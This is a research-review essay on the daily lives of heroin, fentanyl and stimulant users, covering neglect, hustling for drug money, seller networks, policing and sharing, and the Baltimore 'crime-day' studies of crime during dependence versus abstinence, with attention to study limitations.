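In Philadelphia, nine of Reed and colleagues' participants took stimulants, or took more of them, to counteract sedation, often for safety. One said he did it so that nobody would steal his things.

All these studies rely on users' self-reports, and none measured how much work anyone got done. People may also prefer to describe a drug as a tool for work than as a pleasure. Combining the drugs is also dangerous. Many users believe methamphetamine prevents or reverses an opioid overdose, but Fredericksen and colleagues cite research in which people who used both drugs had more non-fatal overdoses. Even so, some opioid users pay extra and take more risk to stay active, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they want nothing more than to lie still.

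### Food, wounds, work and family

Neglect is easy to find among people who use drugs heavily. In Kensington, 30 of the 40 participants had wounds, which they linked to xylazine, and some had stayed open for months or years. Seventeen had relied on a food bank in the past year, and only nine had a house or flat of their own. In Aronson and colleagues' New York study, 70 of the 102 participants had incomes below $10,000 a year.

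The same Kensington participants also sought help. In the past year, 32 of them had used treatment services for drug use and 30 had been tested for HIV, hepatitis C or another infection. Christina could not change her dressings outdoors in the cold. Brianna said hospitals would not admit her until her condition was worse. Two people said shame about their wounds discouraged them from seeking care. Wounds in this group can go untreated because patients did not try to get them treated or because they tried and failed.

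Stimulants cause a different kind of neglect. Someone who has been awake for three days on them has probably missed most meals, because the drugs suppress hunger. Doctors sometimes prescribe them for weight loss for this reason. The man who worked for three weeks to keep his family warm looked after them but wore himself out. A 49-year-old woman in North Carolina took a little methamphetamine to keep up with her chores and help her father.

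Small children are the hardest to care for, because they need an adult who is both awake and present. An adult who nods for an hour or goes out for an hour to meet a dealer leaves the child without supervision, so a report of an unsupervised child, like a missed school run, could have either cause.

### Incapacity or diversion

Such neglect has two possible explanations. The drug may make people incapable because they are asleep, confused, or exhausted after a binge. Or they may be capable, but the drug diverts time and money from rent, food and family. If diversion is the main cause, people should look after themselves better when the drug becomes cheap and easy to find. If incapacity is the main cause, they should do no better, and might do worse because they can afford more of the drug.

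Something close to this experiment happened in San Francisco when fentanyl displaced heroin. By 2022 fentanyl cost about $10 a gram, and people could smoke it in seconds on the street. Jamie, one of the people in *Stability or versatility*, had injected heroin. Looking for it, buying it and finding a usable vein would "consume my whole day", she said. With smoked fentanyl she could "have a day" and even get a job. Her account supports diversion, although she did not say she had a job. It also shows that diversion includes more than the search for a seller, because damaged veins took up her time even after she had bought the heroin.

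Other smokers in the same city had the opposite experience. Caroline smoked once or twice an hour throughout the day and was not proud of it. Russell used two to three grams a day and often nodded off holding hot equipment, which burned him. Some fentanyl users in *They say it's fentanyl, but they honestly look like Perc 30s* also found that it disrupted their daily routines more than heroin did. The cheap supply seems to have freed time for some people and let others spend more time sedated. *Stability or versatility* and *Innovation and adaptation* draw on the same interviews, so they are not independent evidence, and neither reports how many people had each experience.

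In Philadelphia both explanations apply to the same people. Xylazine heavily sedated most of them, and four said that the need for money took up their energy or left them unable to do anything except "hustle". Four is a small number, but they happened to mention this in conversations mainly about xylazine.

Poverty and homelessness can produce the same signs without drug use. A person who sleeps outdoors may doze all day because the nights are dangerous. One man in Kensington woke to find that someone had set him and his girlfriend on fire. Ashtyn, who was homeless in San Francisco, lost her bags when she could no longer stay awake. They held the equipment she used to smoke fentanyl, so she went back to injecting. The mill worker in Oregon had eight felony convictions, which closed most other jobs to him whether or not he quit heroin. Drug use can also cause poverty, through lost work, stolen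 money and criminal records, so adjusting for poverty would also remove some of the drug's effect.

The recruitment methods make the problem worse. Reed and colleagues approached people on the street in a neighbourhood known for its drug market. Aronson and colleagues recruited in parks, on shifts such as nine to five on weekdays, when people with ordinary jobs were likely to be at work. Both methods find homeless and unemployed users more easily than employed ones, and neither study had a comparison group of equally poor people who used no drugs. The figures describe how some of the worst-off users live, but they cannot show how much of that the drug caused or what share of all dependent people live that way.

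## The daily work of obtaining heroin and fentanyl

Johnson, Goldstein and colleagues (1983), in *The Economic Behavior of Street Opiate Users*, describe how their co-author, the anthropologist Edward Preble, first came across heroin. In the late 1950s Preble ran an after-school centre in Manhattan, where one of his jobs was to stop the local gangs from fighting. When he returned from his summer holiday in 1957, the previous year's fighters were quiet and sleepy. He credited his own work until he learned they were using heroin. Over the next 25 years he got to know the city's users, went to their weddings and funerals, and came to see them very differently.

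In "Taking Care of Business" (1969), Preble and John Casey disputed the idea that heroin users were apathetic people escaping from life. They interviewed patients in the addiction unit of Manhattan State Hospital, and observed and talked to users in East Harlem, the Lower East Side, Yorkville and Claremont, where about 85 per cent of the hospital's addicted patients lived. They argued that street heroin was so expensive and weak that getting enough of it was a full-time career. In their view, heroin gave poor users little escape from their problems, but pursuing it gave them a purpose and something to do all day.

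In the early 1980s Johnson and colleagues, including Preble, measured this daily work. They asked 201 opiate users in Harlem what they had earned, stolen, bought, received and injected, at first over the previous day and later over the past week. They recorded at least 33 days for each person and 11,417 days in all. For the Heroin Lifestyle Study (Hanson, Beschner and colleagues, 1985), former heroin users interviewed 124 Black men in Chicago, New York, Washington and Philadelphia. From 1994 to 2006 the anthropologist Philippe Bourgois and the photographer Jeff Schonberg followed a changing group of about twenty homeless injectors for *Righteous Dopefiend* (2009). The group camped beside the freeways of San Francisco, and the two researchers sometimes slept in the camps.

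### Waking up

The first dose of the day is easiest to get for someone who planned for it the night before. The San Francisco injectors tried to set money aside for a "morning wake-up shot", and anyone who hadn't woke up with a running nose and needed somebody else's heroin. One cold sunrise, Sonny came to Hank's camp with heroin he couldn't inject himself because the veins in his arms and legs were too scarred. Hank had no heroin, but he was known for injecting people painlessly in the neck. He injected Sonny, who paid him with the used cotton filter, which still held a little of the drug.

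For *Experiences of non-prescribed opioid use during opioid agonist therapy* (2026), Clarke, Holloway and colleagues interviewed ten people in Toronto who took a prescribed substitute such as methadone and still used other opioids. One, Joyce, described waking up and wondering how and where she would get her pills, and whether she would get any that day. Laura took fentanyl before bed so that she would be less ill in the morning and could manage the trip to the pharmacy for her methadone.

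Many users say that fentanyl withdrawal is worse than heroin withdrawal. *You take care of people, people will take care of you* (Gould, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 30 opioid users in Los Angeles in 2021 and 2022. One of them, Emery, said that a heroin user could pass the time with a pill or a joint, whereas a fentanyl user could do nothing until the next dose. She avoided fentanyl herself, so she was describing other people.

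The clinical evidence on whether fentanyl makes withdrawal worse is mixed. *Treating Opioid Use Disorder and Opioid Withdrawal in the Context of Fentanyl* cites a study in which patients starting treatment received naloxone, which blocks opioids and immediately triggers withdrawal. Those who had recently taken fentanyl became no sicker than the others. A second study found worse withdrawal after recent fentanyl use among people entering a residential trial, even though staff were giving them morphine. The shorter interval between doses may affect a user's day as much as the severity of the illness. Suzette, in Toronto, said she was sick three hours after smoking fentanyl, while the San Francisco heroin injectors usually had five to eight hours.

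### Raising the money

The men in the Heroin Lifestyle Study got up early to go "on the job", which usually meant hustling. They most often named theft as their main hustle, followed by legitimate work. Others borrowed from family and friends, talked people out of money, or sold drugs. Fields and Walters (1985), in *Hustling*, a chapter of the same book, found that men generally preferred the kind of hustle they had the skills and contacts for, but few could rely on it alone, because shops installed anti-theft devices, householders fitted locks and alarms, and undercover police appeared.

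*‘It gives you nothing but it takes away everything’*, a study of people who inject drugs in Puerto Rico, reports that participants needed from $11 to $100 or more a day for heroin and cocaine. Eighty-seven per cent of them had no job. They begged outside pharmacies and banks, washed cars, carried groceries and watched over parked cars.

Users live on more than cash, so Johnson and colleagues counted four kinds of income. The table compares people who used heroin six or seven days a week with those who used it two days or fewer. It shows income for a full year out of prison, in dollars of the time.

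| Source of income | Daily users | Irregular users |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from crime, including drug dealing | $11,292 | $4,451 |
| Cash from jobs, welfare, family and other legal sources | about $4,000 | about $4,000 |
| Drugs received without paying cash, mostly for work in the drug trade | $4,016 | about a ninth as much |
| Food, shelter and drugs that other people paid for | $4,857 | $2,484 |
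| Total | almost $24,000 | about $11,000 |

Legal income was the same in both groups, so daily users got the extra heroin through crime, work in the drug trade and other people's help. Some people sold drugs themselves, but more of them did low-level work, steering buyers to a seller, advertising a seller's goods or buying for someone else. This work brought in more drugs than direct selling did. It takes little capital, but it depends on knowing who is selling, what the drugs are like and whom to trust.

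The rewards were small. Crimes other than drug dealing brought in an average of $16 a day. The average user spent $7,252 a year in cash on drugs and $4,257 on everything else, which was less than the poverty line of $4,729 for someone living alone. Most had no home of their own, and relatives and girlfriends housed and fed them in return for some groceries or an occasional gift of cash.

Some ways of raising money look passive. Bourgois, Martinez and colleagues (2006), in *Reinterpreting Ethnic Patterns among White and African American Men Who Inject Heroin*, compared the men in the San Francisco camps. The African American men saw themselves as successful outlaws. They dressed well, hid their homelessness and thought begging was degrading. The white men called themselves sick, wore tattered clothes and got most of their money by begging, with some from day labour. They told the public they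 were homeless even when they had somewhere to stay, because it brought in help. A man slumped beside a cup was therefore using a passive appearance to earn money.

Bourgois and colleagues then checked these impressions against a survey of 1,068 men in the city who injected heroin daily. Among those aged 45 or over, 33 per cent of white men and 17 per cent of African American men reported income from begging. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many reported income from jobs, crime, social services, or family and friends. People may under-report crime in a face-to-face interview, which could have hidden a difference. The men who called themselves defeated apparently had much the same range of sources of income as those who called themselves outlaws.

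Women were missing from Preble and Casey's account, and the Heroin Lifestyle Study interviewed only men. Richert (2022), in *Taking Care of Business in a Male-Dominated Drug Economy*, talked to 27 women in Malmö, Sweden. About half mainly used heroin and the rest amphetamine. They sold drugs or sex, stole and committed fraud, and most also received benefits or a pension. Men kept them out of burglaries, paid them less for stolen goods and charged them more for drugs, so a woman might have to steal more than a man to buy the same dose. Some women cultivated a reputation for toughness, some relied on sexuality, and others did business quietly and made sure people could trust them.

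People who urgently need heroin or fentanyl can still have scruples about how they get it. Most men in the Heroin Lifestyle Study said they avoided violent crime. In Toronto, Angelina stole to pay for fentanyl but disliked stealing. She preferred her prescribed drugs because she felt she had earned them by making the trip to collect them. Ryan, in Los Angeles, said people in fentanyl withdrawal would steal their own belongings and pawn them. His calling this theft suggests he felt strongly that withdrawal had left them unable to choose. All of these people were describing themselves or their acquaintances to a stranger, and may have made themselves sound more reluctant than they were.

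### Finding a seller and a usable drug

Once users have the money, they need a seller who is available, has drugs to sell and won't cheat them. Emery kept about nine sellers in three separate supply networks, because any of them might be arrested or dead the next day. She ranked the networks by quality and avoided the one whose heroin was most often contaminated with fentanyl. Isaac relied on one main seller and one backup. If he lost both, he went down a list of friends who used and asked them who they bought from.

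Theo, by contrast, bought his fentanyl from the same source for four years. In return he got larger bags, credit when he was short, and friendship. Lucas had sold drugs for his supplier in another city. When he reached Los Angeles with no drugs and hardly any money, he called the supplier, who wired him about $1,000 and told him not to pay it back. This was unusually generous. Gould and colleagues cite research showing that ordinary credit can leave buyers with debts and a damaged reputation, and expose them to violence.

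A good arrangement for getting money and drugs can make the search very short. *A qualitative exploration of daily path and daily routine*, a study of people who inject drugs in Ukraine, describes Tetiana, a 42-year-old whose criminal record kept her from getting a job. She lived on money from her boyfriend and a child allowance, pooled it with people she knew, and bought from a dealer she had gone to school with. On some days her drug seeking may have amounted to a few calls and one errand, which still took planning but hardly resembled a full-time career.

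### Police and thieves

Frank and Felix, two of the San Francisco men, injected in a space beneath two freeways that they called "the hole". To reach it they ran across an exit ramp where cars came round a blind bend, then edged along a beam six inches wide. They went there to hide from the police, although their own camp was only a quarter of a mile away. For part of the study, users could legally get syringes from the city's needle exchange, but carrying them without a prescription was illegal, and syringes were the most common cause of arrests and tickets in the group. Sonny carried no needle, cooker or cotton when he went out at night to scavenge and burgle, so he had to rely on other people's equipment in the morning.

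Police also evicted people from their camps and confiscated their possessions, including bandages and prescribed medicines. After each eviction, people had to find a new place to sleep as well as their next dose. In Toronto, Suzette and Angelina were afraid of being arrested for theft and going through withdrawal in jail. They believed jails would continue methadone for people already on it but would not start new patients, so they made sure they already had a prescription.

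Other users are a danger too. Isaac said that even friends had stolen from him to buy heroin. He now kept everyone at a distance, so about three quarters of the time he used alone, with nobody to help if he overdosed. Once, after injecting alone, he woke six hours later with no idea what had happened.

### Using and sharing

Frank and Felix were "running partners", meaning they shared everything. One evening that Schonberg recorded, they had a $20 pellet of heroin. Felix had earned it by selling for his supplier, who gave him one free bag for every ten he sold. They dissolved the pellet in the bottom of a crushed drink can, and Felix shouted when Frank drew up more than half. Frank gave some back. He took three attempts to find a vein in his hand, while Felix injected into his arm muscle, and soon both were nodding. Frank, who painted signs for local businesses, would take his turn paying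 for the next bag, which they would need in five to eight hours.

Then Max ran in, sweating and panting. He had carried furniture all day but would not be paid until the next day. Felix gave him the wet cotton, and Max squeezed out enough heroin to hold off the worst of withdrawal until morning. The cotton was worth two dollars at most, and Frank and Felix treated it as rent for sleeping in Max's camp. They also knew he would be paid soon and would probably return the favour. They had chosen the hole partly to avoid Hogan, another man from the camp, who was in withdrawal and had a reputation for being lazy and always broke.

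Bourgois and Schonberg call this a moral economy, in which gifts create debts that people are expected to repay. They conclude that most homeless injectors could not survive alone on the street, and that the generosity often came with cheating. Hogan's exclusion suggests that the system penalised those who brought in too little, so a user who lay around all day would lose this support.

Gould and colleagues found similar sharing among people who used fentanyl in Los Angeles. Leo's friend lent him money when he was short and would not let him be sick. Ruby's friends would give her opioids if she needed them, but she felt her habit was her own responsibility and held back from partying so her money would last the month. In Puerto Rico, by contrast, people usually bought and used drugs individually and only sometimes pooled their money.

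A day of selling came before the evening when Frank and Felix nodded under the freeway, looking like the passive addicts of popular imagination. All three men had some kind of work.

### Whom the fieldworkers met

In 1980, Johnson and colleagues tried to draw a random sample from the blocks of East Harlem but gave up because of practical difficulties. They then hired former heroin users to recruit people who spent most of their time on the street and routinely committed crimes. Because participants were chosen for their criminal activity, the study cannot show that most dependent people are this active or criminal. Johnson and colleagues warn that their findings do not apply even to other opiate users in New York, and that they probably missed many methadone patients with more settled lives.

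Other researchers recruited participants at needle exchanges, methadone clinics and drug consumption sites, so they tended to miss people who were too ill to come or had no need to. There is also a survivor effect. Bourgois and Schonberg remark that homeless heroin users who were not effective hustlers could not have lasted on the street. Those who failed may have entered treatment, gone to jail, moved in with relatives or died, so the people left in the camps were more capable.

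The studies do show that people with severe dependence can sustain effort. Of the 238 people who began the Harlem study, 201 came back for all nine interviews, for a modest payment each time.

The people missing from the fieldwork may not have been passive either, since some had jobs and a regular dealer. The fieldwork cannot show what proportion of dependent people hustle all day for drugs, get them with one phone call, or rely entirely on somebody else to supply them.

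### Illness, waiting and the word "business"

People who spend the day seeking drugs are not necessarily active throughout it. Walters reports in *"Taking Care of Business" Updated* that the men in the Heroin Lifestyle Study spent most of their time getting money and connections, but that their lives were also quite ordinary in some respects. Begging mostly involves sitting, and a buyer may stand on a corner for an hour because the seller is late. Johnson and colleagues recorded each day's crimes, drugs, earnings and spending, but we cannot tell from these records how many hours any of it took.

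Withdrawal also takes up hours and can stop people from working. Methadone did not satisfy Suzette's craving for fentanyl, but she kept taking it because it left her well enough to get up, shower, put on make-up and go out to steal or sell sex. Without it, she might have been too sick to earn the money for a dose. Withdrawal therefore pushes people to seek drugs only up to a point, and someone who is ill enough may lie in bed wanting a dose but unable to go and get one.

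Preble and Casey's title invites a comparison with shopkeepers and salesmen, which can make this life sound better than it is. In a tribute to Preble, who died in 1982, Johnson recalled that he disliked qualifying his claims and thought strong statements got a stronger reaction. *Righteous Dopefiend* opens with a harsher judgement from Max: "There is nothing enjoyable about this life." Bourgois and Schonberg describe hunger, abscesses and violence, as well as relief and pleasure several times a day. They moved people around in time and joined separate conversations, so their scenes are better evidence of how the exchanges worked than of what happened on a particular date.

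Hustling can be active whether or not it is meaningful. Max's day of carrying furniture was hard work whatever he thought of it. Preble and Casey's claim that many street users are busy is well supported, but their claim that the work makes users' lives worthwhile is less so.

### What illegality and price add

Much of this work exists because the drugs are illegal and expensive. In the Harlem study, daily users consumed more than $17,000 worth of drugs a year, while their legal cash income was about $4,000 and roughly covered their other expenses. At a tenth of the price, the same drugs would have cost about $1,700 a year, or less than $5 a day, which a person could get by begging or by working a few hours a week.

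This calculation assumes that people would not take more of a drug if it were cheaper, but some would. Most men in the Heroin Lifestyle Study used heroin about once a day and adjusted their use to its price and availability. When the price rose, they used less heroin as well as hustling more, and if it had fallen, they might have used more heroin instead of gaining free time. Cheap fentanyl had both effects in San Francisco, where some smokers had more free time and others spent their days nodding.

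Illegality adds work that a lower price alone would not remove. Emery would not need nine sellers if none of them could be arrested, and Sonny could carry his own needle if he did not risk arrest for it. A criminal record like Tetiana's also rules out legal jobs that might have paid for the drug.

Poverty and the drug itself account for some of the rest. Homeless people would still have to find food and shelter if heroin were free. Suzette's methadone was free, but she still went out for fentanyl because it took away both physical pain and grief, and methadone did not.

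Another argument is that people come to value the hustle itself. *The Street Addict Role* presents a theory that heroin users belong to a subculture and organise their behaviour and sense of self around its central role. Preble and Casey take a similar view. Fields and Walters trace hustling to poverty and lack of opportunity, and see heroin use as fitting into a way of life that already exists.

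If price and illegality drive the hustle, most of it should stop once a user has a secure supply. If the role or poverty matters, some of it should continue. Angelina, who hated stealing, would probably have given it up at once, while the San Francisco men who took pride in being outlaws might have found it harder to stop.

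## How much crime heroin users commit when dependent and when abstinent

If heroin users commit crimes to pay for the drug, each user should commit much less crime when abstinent than when dependent. In the 1970s researchers in Baltimore interviewed several hundred men about the crimes they had committed in each condition, covering about nine years per man.

### The crime-day

John Ball, a sociologist at Temple University in Philadelphia, came up with a new measure while working through these interviews. He and three colleagues introduced it in the National Institute on Drug Abuse's *Problems of Drug Dependence, 1979* (1979), a volume of conference papers. A crime-day is a 24-hour period in which a person commits one or more crimes. To get a yearly rate, the researchers divided a man's crime-days by his days at risk, meaning days when he was not in custody, and multiplied by 365:

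crime-days per year at risk = (crime-days ÷ days at risk) × 365

The number of crime-days per year, meaning days on which a user commits a crime, can range from 0 to 365. Drug use and possession are not counted, since otherwise every day of heroin use would be a crime-day.

Ball's group wanted a measure that a few extreme offenders could not distort, so they counted crime-days, the days on which a person commits at least one offence. Suppose nine men each commit 50 offences a year and a tenth sells drugs thirty times a day. The tenth man commits 10,950 offences a year, which raises the group's average to 1,140, far from any man's own total. In crime-days, the nine men score at most 50 each and the dealer scores 365, so the average is below 82.

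The measure counts stealing a sandwich the same as a burglary and does not include the time either took. A high rate shows how regularly a man committed crimes, but not how much effort they took.

### Three hours with each man

The main study, *The Day-to-Day Criminality of Heroin Addicts in Baltimore* (Ball, Shaffer and Nurco, 1983), covers 354 men from a list of more than 7,500 opiate users whom the Baltimore police arrested or otherwise identified between 1952 and 1976. The researchers drew men from the list at random, ten white and ten Black for each year, without regard to how much crime they had committed. They traced 98 per cent of the sample and interviewed 92 per cent of those who were alive and not in mental institutions.

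Between 1973 and 1978, interviewers who knew the city's drug scene spoke with each man for about three hours. He divided his life since he first became dependent into dependent periods, abstinent periods and time in custody. *Trends in the Commission of Crime Among Narcotic Addicts* (Nurco, Shaffer and colleagues, 1983) defines a dependent period as a month or more of using narcotics on at least four days a week. For each period, the man listed his crimes and how often he had committed them per day, week or month. To help his memory, the interviewers asked where he had been living and who his friends were at the time.

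In the 1979 paper, an abstinent period could include occasional opiate use and frequent use of other drugs. The 354 men spent 60 per cent of their time at liberty in dependent periods, and 35 of them had no abstinent period.

Police files could not have replaced the interviews, because the men committed crimes far more often than they were arrested. Among the first 243 men interviewed, those who had committed any crime had 2,869 arrests and 473,738 crime-days (days on which they committed a crime), or about one arrest for every 165 crime-days.

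### One man's year

Suppose a man in the study spends 65 days of a year in jail, 200 days dependent on heroin and 100 days abstinent. While dependent, he steals on 100 days and sells drugs on 60, including 20 days when he does both. Stealing from three shops in one afternoon counts as one theft crime-day.

He steals on 100 days and deals on 60, but he does both on 20 of those days, so he commits crimes on only 140 separate days. Ball and colleagues called these composite crime-days and used them to calculate the overall rate. Over 200 days at risk, 140 composite crime-days is equivalent to about 255 crime-days per year. While abstinent, he steals on 22 days, a rate of about 80 a year.

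He actually committed crimes on 162 days that year, counting both periods. The rate of 255 days a year is what he would have reached if he had been free and dependent all year. Using this rate allows a fair comparison between men who used heroin for three months and men who used it for three years.

The men had 513,316 composite crime-days while dependent, a total that counts each day once even if a man committed several kinds of crime that day. Counting each kind of crime separately added another 167,188. Ball and colleagues concluded that the men committed two or more kinds of crime on about a third of their crime-days. A third is an upper limit, because a day with three kinds of crime adds two to the extra count.

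### What the men reported

The table shows the share of days on which the men committed each kind of crime during their first dependent and first abstinent periods. Each period lasted a little over two years on average.

| Kind of crime | First dependent period | First abstinent period |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | 34.2% | 9.2% |
| Drug dealing | 23.1% | 6.3% |
| Confidence games and forgery | 7.4% | 0.5% |
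| Violence | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| Other, such as illegal gambling, pimping and handling stolen goods | 27.6% | 8.2% |
| Any of these | 69.8% | 22.4% |
| Crime-days per year at risk | 255 | 82 |

Over all periods, the men committed crimes at a rate of 255 days a year when dependent (about five days a week) and 65 when abstinent (between one and two days a week). The 1979 paper, which covered only the first 243 men, reported 248 and 41, a sixfold difference. Adding 111 men and recoding the interviews reduced the difference to fourfold, and the first two periods alone give a threefold difference. The rate for dependent men hardly changed between the two analyses, so the ratio fell mainly because the rate for abstinent men was higher in the later one.

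The 354 men accumulated 774,777 crime-days, of which theft made up 37.9 per cent, dealing 26.5 per cent, other crimes 25.6 per cent, confidence games 7.9 per cent and violence 2.1 per cent. The report's text gives an average of 2,119 crime-days per man, but its table gives 2,189, which matches the total divided by 354. Both averages count a day twice if a man stole and dealt on it. If each day is counted once, the average man committed crimes on about 1,700 days, roughly half his days at liberty since he first became dependent.

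When the men relapsed, their crime rate rose again to 244 in the second dependent period and stayed between 244 and 259 through the sixth. The rate in abstinent periods fell from 82 in the first to 45 in the second and 14 in the fourth. The later figures come from fewer men. All 354 had a first dependent period, but only 57 had a sixth, and only 32 had a fourth abstinent period.

Nurco and colleagues followed the same men throughout to check that the trend did not come from men dropping out of the comparison. Among the 78 men with at least three abstinent periods, the crime rate fell from 110 in the first to 87 in the second and 62 in the third. Among the 153 men with at least four dependent periods, it rose from 234 to 259 to 280, then fell to 255 in the fourth. Men who relapsed repeatedly seem to have committed more crime in their first abstinent period than the group as a whole.

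### Daily thieves and occasional ones

The 1979 paper found that the men differed widely, so the average of 255 days does not mean that nearly all of them lived by crime. Over all their time at liberty, dependent or not, the 243 men averaged 178 crime-days a year. Six reported no crime, and 46 others averaged fewer than 50 crime-days a year, so about a fifth of the group committed crimes less than once a week. Another 23 men averaged 350 or more. One man had 9,450 crime-days in total, equal to almost 26 years of daily crime.

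The researchers also grouped the men by their usual crime and how often they committed it. The 41 daily thieves had 348 crime-days a year when dependent and 110, or about two a week, when abstinent. Giving up heroin nearly ended crime among the 57 infrequent thieves, who went from 141 crime-days a year to 7. For the daily thieves, heroin seems to have added to a criminal career that also had other causes.

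### New York and Philadelphia

To find out whether Baltimore was unusual, *Similarity of Crime Rates Among Male Heroin Addicts* (Ball, 1991) compared 617 patients from six methadone programmes in three cities. On average, they were about 37 years old and had used heroin for 11 years. In interviews that began in late 1985, they described the crimes they had committed before treatment, when they were dependent and not incarcerated.

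| City | Crime-days per year at risk | Offences per year | Offences per crime-day |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 217 | 603 | 2.8 |
| Philadelphia | 269 | 631 | 2.3 |
| Baltimore | 227 | 567 | 2.5 |

Ball called the rates remarkably similar, which is true of the number of offences, but Philadelphia's men committed crimes on about a quarter more days than New York's. The last column divides the second by the first to give the number of offences per crime-day, typically two or three, which a count of crime-days alone leaves out.

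A few years earlier, Nurco, Ball and colleagues had interviewed methadone patients in the same three cities for *Comparison by Race/Ethnicity of Narcotic Addict Crime Rates*. Crime varied somewhat by city and ethnic group, but more with whether a man was dependent at the time. In *Comparison by Ethnic Group and City of the Criminal Activities*, which compared Baltimore and New York, Nurco, Shaffer and colleagues (1986) thought that crime among Baltimore's addicts might have increased since the 1970s, but treated this as only suggestive because the two sets of data differed. Ball's Baltimore figure of 227 is below the earlier 255, so it does not support an increase.

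### The case that dependence causes the crime

Ball, Shaffer and Nurco (1983) concluded that heroin addiction causes crime as smoking causes cancer, in that it often raises the rate but is not the only cause. Ball, Rosen and colleagues (1981) had made a stronger claim in *Criminality of Heroin Addicts*, that opiate use is the main cause of high crime rates among addicts.

The men's crime rate fell from 255 to 82 when they stopped using heroin and rose to 244 when they started again, which is the best argument that heroin use increased their crime. Upbringing and temperament cannot explain the change because they are the same in both periods, and ageing cannot explain it because the rate went back up.

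But other circumstances may have changed at the same time. A man may stop using heroin because he has married, found a job, moved away from his friends or started reporting to a probation officer, and any of these might reduce his crime even if abstinence had no effect. Crime may also sometimes bring on dependence, because a thief who steals more can buy more heroin. Showing how much of the fall in crime came from abstinence would require comparing dependent and abstinent men whose other circumstances were alike.

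Newer treatment statistics have the same weakness. London Metropolitan University's *A London Met academic explains some of the major takeaways for policymakers* (2026) reports that 29 per cent of people in England who completed drug or alcohol treatment or stayed in it reoffended, compared with 45 per cent of those who dropped out. The people who did not drop out may have had steadier lives before treatment.

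### The police list and the men's memories

The Baltimore sample was drawn from police lists, so it left out men who paid for heroin from their wages and never came to police attention. It probably contains too many men whose dependence led to crime, and comparing each man's dependent and abstinent periods does not correct for this. The three-city results are somewhat reassuring, because Ball found those men through clinics and still got rates between 217 and 269. But people often enter treatment when their lives are at their worst, and some enter under pressure from a court.

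Memory is also a problem, because the men were 34 years old on average and were describing periods that had sometimes ended a decade earlier. In a separate study, the researchers compared the first 243 men's accounts with official records. The men often misdated their first arrest or conviction by a year, but the researchers found no sign that they were hiding or exaggerating crimes. The comparison is a good test of honesty about arrests, but it provides little evidence about the roughly 164 other crime-days for every arrest, which left no record to check.

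A man who sincerely believed that heroin made him a thief might also remember his thefts better from the years when he was using it, which would widen the reported gap between dependence and abstinence. The figures are less exact than they look, because the researchers had to convert answers such as "three or four times a week" into days and estimate how often different crimes fell on the same day.

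### Crime before the first dose

The Baltimore study counted crimes only from the start of dependence, so it cannot show how much crime the men committed before then. Hayhurst, Pierce and colleagues (2017), in *Pathways through opiate use and offending*, reviewed 20 British and American studies that did cover earlier offending. On average, recorded offending began at age 16.7 and opiate use at 19.6. Heroin therefore did not turn most of these people into offenders, but in 14 of 15 independent samples their offending rates rose after they started using it. The evidence for a rise was strongest for theft and much weaker for violence.

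These studies mostly compared people before and after they started using opiates, but offending rises steeply in the teens whether or not someone uses drugs. A boy who first tries heroin at 17 would probably have committed more offences at 18 than at 15 even without the drug. None of the 20 studies properly allowed for this rise by comparing users with similar people of the same age who did not use opiates, and none collected data after 1987.

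*Insights into the link between drug use and criminality* (Pierce, Hayhurst and colleagues, 2017) compared the police records of 18,965 people who tested positive for opiates with those of 78,838 who tested negative for both opiates and cocaine. Police in England took the saliva tests between 2005 and 2009 from people arrested for theft, drug offences and some other crimes. The police records went back to the age of ten, and treatment records showed when about two thirds of the opiate users had first taken the drug.

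Before they first used opiates, the men already offended at twice the rate of the comparison group, and the women at 2.8 times the rate. Afterwards, the men's recorded offences rose from 1.2 to 2.8 a year. Adjusting for age and year of birth removed most of that increase, and the table shows the adjusted changes.

| Recorded offences | Change after first opiate use, men | Change after first opiate use, women |
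|---|---|---|
| All offences | +16% | +100% |
| Shoplifting, other minor theft, fraud, prostitution and drug supply | +72% | +118% |
| Burglary, robbery and vehicle crime | +25% | +76% |
| Violence | −25% | no clear change |

The 16 per cent increase in men is much smaller than the threefold difference in Baltimore, but the studies measured different things. Pierce and colleagues compared the years before and after first use, and the later years could include periods of light use or abstinence. Ball and colleagues compared periods of dependence with periods of abstinence. An English man whose offending doubled whenever he was dependent could therefore show only a modest average increase after first use.

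Police records also miss a larger share of some people's crimes than of others'. In Baltimore, the men who committed the most crimes were less likely to be arrested for each one. If the same was true in England, police records would understate how much offending rose when people became dependent. But intoxicated people may be easier to catch, which would make the records overstate the rise.

The findings on violence are harder to reconcile. The Baltimore men reported committing violent crime on 18 times as many days in their first dependent period as in their first abstinent one, whereas violence by English men fell relative to the comparison group after first use. Part of the disagreement may come from how the studies classified robbery, which Pierce and colleagues counted with burglary and the Baltimore researchers may have counted as violence. Even the Baltimore men committed violent crimes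 on only about one day in 43 when dependent, and most of their crimes were nonviolent ways of getting money.

The English study's comparison group is a weakness as well as a strength, because everyone in it had committed an offence. The study therefore cannot show how opiate users differ from people who never come into contact with the police. A third of the opiate users also had no known age of first use. Still, the results fit an explanation in which people who go on to use heroin already commit more crime than others, and heroin then adds to it, mainly through small thefts and similar ways of raising money.

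### The price of heroin

If heroin use increases crime because users need money for the drug, the increase should depend on its price. Hayhurst and colleagues describe an American study of methadone patients in which arrests rose more after daily use began in later generations than in earlier ones. The researchers attributed this to more expensive heroin and heavier policing. Hayhurst and colleagues also note that some older British research took place when doctors could prescribe heroin, and give this as one reason not to expect a constant link between heroin and crime. Later trials in which clinics supplied heroin test the effect of price more directly.

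The price of drugs does not fully explain users' crime. Hayhurst and colleagues also cite research in which theft was more closely associated with people's behaviour and background than with their spending on drugs. The Baltimore men committed crimes on about 18 per cent of their abstinent days, and occasional heroin use is unlikely to account for all of those crimes. The figure of 255 crime-days is best read as the rate for men known to the police in one American city, at the prices they faced.

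### Dependent people who commit little crime

In some places, offenders blame other drugs more often than heroin. *Extent of illicit drug and alcohol involvement in crime* (2025) reports that 45 per cent of 2,249 Australian police detainees attributed their offending in 2019 to drugs or alcohol. They most often named methamphetamine (27.6 per cent) and alcohol (16.5 per cent).

Records from health services include people whom police samples miss. *Receipt of medications for opioid use disorders among veterans* covers 65,883 patients of the US veterans' health service with a diagnosis of opioid use disorder in 2021 and 2022. Only 10.5 per cent had any legal involvement on record, but their average age was 55, and younger users may well commit more crime.

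In New South Wales, *Factors Associated With Adult Incarceration Among People With Opioid Use Disorder* reports that 124 of 297 people had never been to prison. The study left out 82 people first taken into custody before they were 18. With them included, about a third of the group had never been in custody. In this group, 84 per cent had no job and as many had been homeless at some time, so poverty and dependence together do not always lead to prison.

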